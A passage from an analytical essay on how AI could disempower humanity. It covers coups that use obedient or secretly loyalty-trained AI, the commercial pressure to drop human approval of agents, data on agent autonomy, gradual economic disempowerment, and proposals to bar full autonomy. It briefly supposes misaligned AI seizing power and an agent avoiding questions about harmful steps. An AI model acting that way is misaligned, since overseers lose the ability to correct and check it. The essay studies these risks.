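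Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or substantially increased it, but they probably did not triple it.

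The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was modest. The models often gave them incorrect technical details, which are hard for novices to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to do something that is hard to describe. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

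These results are for the models of mid-2025. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice using them. Better software around a model might also correct some of the errors that made the novices fail. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial is a useful baseline, but it would be a mistake to cite it in late 2026 as evidence that AI gives novices little help.

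The trial could also overstate what a novice can do in the real world. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial also did not examine experts, who are better able to recognise a model's mistakes and may benefit more from using it. Anthropic seems to take the danger seriously. WDBO, an American news station, reports that the company said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models.

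A biological attack could kill a great many people without giving the attacker control over the survivors. It would permanently disempower humanity only if it caused extinction or destroyed people's ability to recover, and a trial of laboratory skills provides no evidence about either. Somebody who wants to rule others must instead get enough people to obey.

### One human in the loop or many

A company can protect itself against a dishonest employee by requiring a second signature. The employee then has to deceive a colleague or find one who is also dishonest. Armies, governments and large companies have many similar checks. For example, a general who orders an attack on parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out.

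Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but special forces commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If obedient AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, those people would no longer have the chance to refuse.

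Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people might use AI to disempower others. A head of state or military leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others then install in the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use its advice on strategy, weapons and persuasion to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

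As an illustration, suppose that a coup needs the cooperation of 100 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing. If each would cooperate with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If AI systems replaced 90 of the 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses would rise to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten points would still have a human in the loop, each as willing to refuse as before, but the protection came mostly from the number of people who had to agree.

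This calculation exaggerates one soldier's power to stop a coup. A leader can usually replace one soldier who refuses, so it may take a whole unit to stop him. Soldiers' decisions also depend on what the others do. A soldier who sees his comrades obeying may be afraid to refuse, while a few early refusals can persuade many others to join them. But replacing most of the soldiers with AI would also make it harder for the rest to act together.

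The argument also depends heavily on the AI being obedient. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders. If all of an army's drones used the same model trained this way, they might all refuse at once, whereas a leader with human soldiers could keep looking for a unit willing to obey. But someone who could secretly retrain the model would gain the obedience of the whole army in one step. Requiring many people to approve changes to the model could then matter as much as needing many soldiers once did.

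None of the misuse that Anthropic reported comes close to a coup. The case that people could use AI to stage one rests on history and on predictions about what AI will be able to do, and is much more speculative than the evidence about espionage. But it bears much more directly on disempowerment, because it explains how a small group could gain control over everyone else.

### Could people recover from it?

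If one person used AI to rule the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still shape the future of civilisation. But nearly everyone would still suffer domination, and people whom the ruler deprived of food, shelter or social ties would also suffer incapacitation.

A more serious objection is that such a regime might not last. Dictators die, their allies turn against them, their subjects rebel and foreign armies defeat them. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence over civilisation's long-term course. Anyone who describes a scenario in which the ruler stays in control for ever therefore needs to explain how that would happen, not just assume it.

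AI could make some of these means less realistic. A ruler with obedient AI police would have fewer allies to fear, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did most of the work. Other countries might still resist, especially if they had comparable AI systems, and the ruler would still die. But a successor could inherit the machines, which would obey him too. A very long dictatorship is therefore a real danger, but it is harder to show that it would be permanent than to show that a small group could seize power.

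### The limits of one person's attention

A would-be ruler who replaces people with AI still has to direct the AI. One person has enough attention to direct only so many systems, which limits a person using AI more than it would limit AI systems acting for themselves.

The espionage example gives a rough idea of the limit. If an operator spends two to ten minutes on a task for every one to four hours the AI works on it, he could keep between 6 and 120 tasks going at once. Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10% to 20% of the effort suggests a smaller advantage, with each person accomplishing five to ten times as much as he could alone. This may be because the estimate includes work such as choosing targets and preparing the campaign.

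Suppose somebody needs 100,000 AI agents to control a country, and each agent needs ten minutes of human attention for every four hours of work. One operator could direct 24 agents, so he would need nearly 4,200 operators, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If the agents needed those ten minutes only once every 40 hours, about 420 operators would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that greater autonomy reduces the number of accomplices he needs, even if the AI doesn't seek power itself.

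Limits on an AI's autonomy offer some protection against misuse, though much less against a lone criminal than against a would-be dictator. A criminal may need only a few agents, which he can direct himself. A dictator would have to control a large population for years, and would need many people's help unless the AI rarely needed direction.

A ruler could try to get around the limit by having AI systems supervise other AI systems and report only the most important decisions to him. He would then depend on reports he could not check, from systems he might not fully understand. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The person attempting the coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, and could not easily use other people to control the AI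 at the same time.

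## Why do AI systems gain autonomy, and can the gain be limited?

Companies, like would-be dictators, can run short of human attention. If an employee must approve every payment that a company's AI agent drafts, the company can pay bills only as fast as she can check them. The simplest way to get more work out of the agent is to seek her approval less often, and the company may do so for ordinary commercial reasons.

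Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that pressures of this kind make tool AI, which only gives advice, unstable. The word "want" in the title is figurative. Much of the argument is about what customers, companies and armies will choose, and that part would hold even if no AI system wanted anything.

### What approval costs

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a fraction h of a process's time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a program that trades shares, better software can at most double the program's speed.

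Suppose an employee spends an hour on an invoice, including six minutes approving the payment, and an AI takes over the other 54 minutes.

| Time the AI needs for its part | Total with approval | Total without approval | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 5.4 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 32 seconds | 6.5 minutes | 32 seconds | 12 times |

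Approval takes six minutes in every row and may catch as many errors in the last row as in the first, but its share of the time spent on the job grows from a small part to nearly all of it. The delay may not matter much, because the agent can prepare other invoices while it waits. The company is still limited because one employee can approve only 80 payments in an eight-hour day, however many the agent prepares.

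Customers also pay more for action than for advice. Gwern writes that people would rather reach their destination without having to drive than get good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that AI laboratories build agents because doing so makes business sense and their users want them.

Competition can push a company to give AI more autonomy than it would otherwise choose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI. Suppose two rivals each earn £10 million a year while both require human approval. If only one drops the requirement, it earns £14 million and the other earns £5 million. If both drop it, prices fall and accidents become more common, and each earns £8 million.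 Each firm earns more by dropping the requirement, whatever its rival does, but both earn less than if they had kept it.

This result depends on invented numbers. Suppose the first firm to drop approval had a serious accident and its customers left. It might then earn £9 million instead of £14 million. Neither firm would have a reason to drop approval first, though each would still drop it if the other did. So competition rewards the firm that delegates most when the gains come quickly and somebody else bears the losses, or when the losses are too rare to show up in the accounts, but it doesn't always do so.

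The last pressure comes from the reviewers, who lose skill as the AI does more of the work. Bainbridge described this in factories in 1983. Gwern finds a more recent case in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and the humans chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the programs' opening moves.

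Chess players could see that human intervention had begun to worsen their results, because every game has a clear outcome. Few workplaces have such a clear measure. If a reviewer prevents one disaster in ten years, her manager will see no benefit from her work in almost any month. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can decline even before an AI takes over the work. If people expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to train for it, and their employers have less reason to pay for the training. Fewer people can then do the task well, which makes it more attractive to automate.

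### Do agents also learn better?

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool at any task. Acting also produces better information. A medical trial that researchers can stop or adjust as results come in often needs a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Similarly, an AI can learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next.

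This is plausible, and developers now train leading models partly on tasks in which they act. But most of the actions in Gwern's examples take place inside the computer. A system that chooses its own training examples has more autonomy than one that doesn't, but no more control over anyone's bank account. Language models also acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which required no action in the world. The argument gives developers a reason to let systems make choices while they learn, but much less reason to let them spend money or send messages without approval.

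*Tools want to become agents* gives a separate argument that applies even to an AI that only makes plans. A user might ask such an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with her money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of her resources, and may be the most capable one, so the best plan probably gives it much of the work. An honest AI could therefore recommend a larger role for itself simply because the recommendation was correct. She could refuse, but she would be choosing a plan she expected to work less well.

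### From suggesting a payment to making it

The payment system shows how a company might get from advice to autonomy in steps that each look reasonable.

| Stage | How a payment happens | If the employee does nothing | What the company gives up at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | The AI recommends a payment, and she makes it through the bank's website | No payment | |
| Acting with approval | The AI fills in the payment, and she clicks "approve" | No payment | The checking she did while entering the details, and the barrier between the AI and the bank |
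| Acting unless stopped | The AI pays after an hour unless she objects | The payment goes out | The safe default |
| Acting and reporting | The AI pays at once, and she reads a weekly summary | The payment goes out | The chance to prevent a mistake instead of repairing it |

The move from the first stage to the second adds risks, although it looks like the smallest move because the employee still decides about every payment. Before, the AI could not reach the bank at all. Now only the approval software prevents it from making a payment without her approval, so a flaw in that software would be enough to let one through. She is also less likely to notice that a supplier's account number has changed, because she no longer copies the numbers herself.

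At the third stage, a payment she fails to examine in time goes out anyway instead of being delayed. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a month, 20 of which are harmful, and she fails to examine 5% of all payments in time. If her approval is required, those 500 payments are late. If it isn't, they go out unexamined, and on average one of them is harmful. Suppliers complain about late payments at once, but the company may not discover the harmful payment for months, so the new arrangement will probably seem like an improvement.

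A company would normally justify each increase in autonomy by the AI's good record at the previous stage. But the AI and the employee produced that record together. If she quietly rejected ten bad payments last year, those payments don't appear in the company's losses, and a manager who looks only at losses will conclude that the AI doesn't need her. Before removing her from the process, the company should at least count the payments she rejected and find out how many would have done damage.

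### How much autonomy people give agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how much autonomy users have given AI agents. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and others in software that customers had built on the company's models.

A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat from mid-January as many new users arrived. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. This suggests that users' growing trust, their more ambitious projects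 and product improvements contributed to it, along with the models' abilities.

Users also changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupted Claude | About 5% | About 9% |

Many experienced users stopped approving each action and instead stepped in when they saw a need. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they were still watching. That may be right, but experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or correct Claude, and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions were mostly meant to get the work done, so they don't show whether the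 same users would notice a rare and harmful action that looked like progress.

Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This habit is useful, but it protects people only if the system recognises that it should ask, and a misaligned agent would be especially unlikely to ask about the steps that people most needed to see.

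Outside Claude Code, the researchers could examine only individual actions. In a sample of 998,481, 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, which is a small share but still about 8,000 actions. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes were probably hardest to spot. Involvement fell because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

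These data come from one company, and nearly half of the actions outside Claude Code were in software engineering. The researchers often couldn't distinguish real work from tests, or see whether a person checked the result later. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that models complete longer tasks in tests than users assign them, and that its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 while Claude's success on their hardest tasks doubled. This is stronger evidence about whether Claude gets the work done than about what happens when an agent does something its user would have forbidden. Anthropic also has a financial interest in its conclusion, because it sells agents and customers who supervise less can use more of them.

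Claude Code asked for approval by default during the study, so users had to choose to give it up. Later in 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking by a classifier the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. A change of default also affects people who never thought about the question, so one company's decision can move many users from one stage to the next in a day.

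### When institutions no longer need people

So far, each loss of control has been local, such as one company paying a fraudulent invoice or one programmer losing some files. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many separate decisions to give AI systems more autonomy could together disempower humanity, even if no AI system ever seeks power and every system does what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests at all. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also serve people because they need people to function. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep enough of the population healthy,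 educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence that comes from being needed because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If wages shrink as a share of income, a smaller share of production will go toward what workers want, unless governments redistribute the money.

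Workers might lose influence over the economy without feeling poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, but wages fall to 10% of the total. Workers now earn 100 units, so they can buy two-thirds more than before if prices stay the same, but their spending directs 10% of the economy instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet basic needs, which could happen if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until 100 units bought less than 60 did before.

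People could try to protect their incomes through politics, but the same process would affect politics too. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work and goodwill, and may also be better able to influence what they think. The institutions that might correct one another could all be becoming less responsive to people at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues believe that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system faithful to its developers' intentions would not be enough.

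One difficulty with the argument is that people own the machines. If wages fall to 10% of income, most of the rest goes to people who own AI systems, land and other capital, either directly or through companies and funds. The economy would then still serve some people, though only a rich minority. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may hand their decisions to AI as well, because human oversight is too slow, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. This reply requires owners to lose control of their capital, in addition to workers losing wages. An owner who lets an AI manage her investments can still dismiss it, at least while she understands enough to want to. If owners keep control, the argument implies extreme inequality, which would disempower most people but not humanity as a whole.

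Institutions also look after some people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old, so this doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies whose governments need little from their citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive losing some of their economic basis if they are in place first.

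A third objection is that people would have powerful AI of their own. If the systems do what their users ask, a voter could ask one whether a new law weakened her position, and a trade union could ask another for a strategy. Kulveit and colleagues assume that faithful AI will make companies and states much better at getting what they want, so they need to explain why it would not do the same for ordinary people. Part of the explanation is that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it. Each firm in the earlier example knew that both would be better off with approval. But AI might also make it easier to negotiate and enforce agreements, and Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect this effect to be smaller than the advantage AI gives companies and states.

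These objections make permanent disempowerment less likely, but they do not remove the pressures towards it. The argument also assumes that AI will replace nearly all human labour and that institutions will not adapt in time. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how quickly the change happens.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold an opposing view, which they call AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They say that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at every link.

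AI comes into wide use in four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates the first three with programming: a language model is a capability, a code editor that contains it is a product, and people making simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model removes few of them. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first models that reasoned at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

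Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and that they should. A model can't give itself a bank account, a licence to practise medicine or the legal right to sign a contract, however much it improves its own design. They therefore think people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right goals. In the terms used here, they expect efficacy to stay limited even if ability does not.

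Control also has commercial value, which works against the pressures Gwern describes. A business that can't predict what its agent will do can't make reliable promises to its customers, and it may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

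The evidence so far fits this account in part. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth has been average, unemployment has been below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation have gained workers and higher pay. Similarly, in Anthropic's sample of agent actions from early 2026, no field outside software accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample overstates software's share of deployments because programming takes many small actions.

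Adoption has been fast in software, though. By April 2026, AI was writing most of the code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, and Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude led rose steeply between February and August. Software is unusually easy to automate because people can run a program to see whether it works, and law or medicine may take much longer. But AI companies are software companies, so the barriers are lowest in the work that produces more capable AI. Slow adoption in hospitals would therefore be poor evidence of how fast AI companies were giving up control.

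Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions also look less secure now. For example, they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI outperformed professional fundraisers. The donors gave up too little for this to refute the prediction, but it is evidence against it.

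AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both halves of the case, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that control without alignment is not enough. The disagreement about control, which is partly about people, seems to me the more important one here.

External limits can hold back a very capable system only while companies and governments keep them in place, and the people who could remove them often have a commercial reason to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, so they would probably agree that the limits need defending. They also don't claim that slow adoption protects against everything. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adapt to it.

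### Proposals to bar full autonomy

If pressure on individual companies is the problem, a rule that binds all of them is an obvious remedy. Two papers from 2025 argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI, but they define "fully autonomous" differently.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, classify systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines.

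| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When to follow one set path or another | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including which tool to use | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
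| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing built into the program |

They would prohibit only the last type, which they describe as able to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that developers know which functions exist in the other four types and can therefore block the dangerous ones. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that nobody foresaw.

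In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that people set, those at the second also adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the third develop their own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. They think some of their reasons for opposing full autonomy will remain valid however good the technology becomes.

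The two rules would treat today's systems differently. A coding agent that writes and runs a new program to finish a user's task appears to be fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, unless its permissions count as predefined constraints. It isn't fully autonomous on the other scale, because the user chose the objective. If the first rule covers such agents, it would prohibit some of the most widely used AI products. If permissions exempt them, nearly every developer could claim an exemption, and the rule's effectiveness would depend on how good the permissions were.

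The second rule is easier to accept but harder to apply. Inspectors can check whether a program runs code that a model has written, but they can't easily tell whether a system has developed its own objective or only chosen a subgoal that serves its user's. The rule also relies heavily on oversight but doesn't define good oversight. Adewumi and colleagues leave that to developers and others in each field, and the experiments on approval show that a nominal overseer may provide little protection.

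The evidence in both papers is weaker than their conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues examined product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks they found by the values involved, such as privacy and safety. This is a sensible way to list what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often things go wrong. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they also list benefits that grow with autonomy, such as efficiency and help for disabled people. To support this conclusion, they would have to show that these benefits stop growing before systems become fully autonomous.

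Adewumi and colleagues cite a count of AI incidents reported in the international media, which stayed below 100 for seven years, then rose to over 600 after February 2023. The rise followed the launch of ChatGPT, when far more people began using AI and far more journalists began writing about it. The count doesn't separate autonomous systems from others, so it can't show that autonomy caused the increase.

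Autonomy alone is also not a good measure of danger. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule based only on autonomy would therefore restrict the routine checks but not the handling of chemicals. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the results fit the distinction between autonomy and efficacy.

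An alternative is to require approval only for actions that could do serious damage, such as transfers above a certain sum or changes to the agent's own permissions. Anthropic similarly advises governments not to require approval of every action, but to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the system and intervene. That advice suits Anthropic's business, and "in a position to intervene" could mean very little unless the company had to demonstrate it with tests. Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions would also miss the cumulative harm from many small transfers, each below the limit.

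Every version of the rule would make services slower and more expensive. In some work the delay would be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, often has to brake before a person could approve it. Adewumi and colleagues openly accept some of these drawbacks. They want companies to keep human oversight even where full automation would be possible and profitable, partly so that workers have time to learn new skills. If only some countries adopted the rule, firms in the others would have an advantage.

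Enforcement would be harder still. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that governments could control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is difficult to obtain, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. The essay is arguing against restrictions on releasing models, but restrictions on autonomy would be even harder to enforce, because anyone with a capable model can easily turn it into an agent. A ban could restrain large companies, which have offices, auditors and reputations, but it would do much less to stop a criminal with his own computers. It might still be worthwhile, because large companies run the most capable systems and make the decisions that could leave institutions dependent on AI.

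### Taking autonomy back

A company that has given its agent too much freedom can, in principle, withdraw that freedom, perhaps within a minute, by changing a setting so that the agent needs approval again. Whether the company can keep working afterwards depends on what the company did while the agent had that freedom.

Suppose the agent now makes 10,000 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking them all would take 83 hours of work a day, which would require more than ten full-time employees. If the company has kept only two, they can check 1,920 payments, about 19% of the total. The company must then leave most of its bills unpaid, approve them without looking, or let the agent make payments without approval again. The two employees may also need more than 30 seconds per payment if they have only read weekly summaries for the past three years.

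Something like this has happened in the armed forces. Gwern reports that American drone operations grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and that human control showed signs of becoming a formality. The Pentagon had insisted that a human would always make the decision, but by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

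Autonomy is easiest to take back soon after people grant it, while they still know how to do the work and the volume is small enough for them to handle. A company that wants to keep this option must keep paying for staff and training that it rarely needs. It could test whether its employees can still take over by requiring them, without warning, to approve the agent's payments for one day every few months, and counting how many bills they manage to examine and pay.
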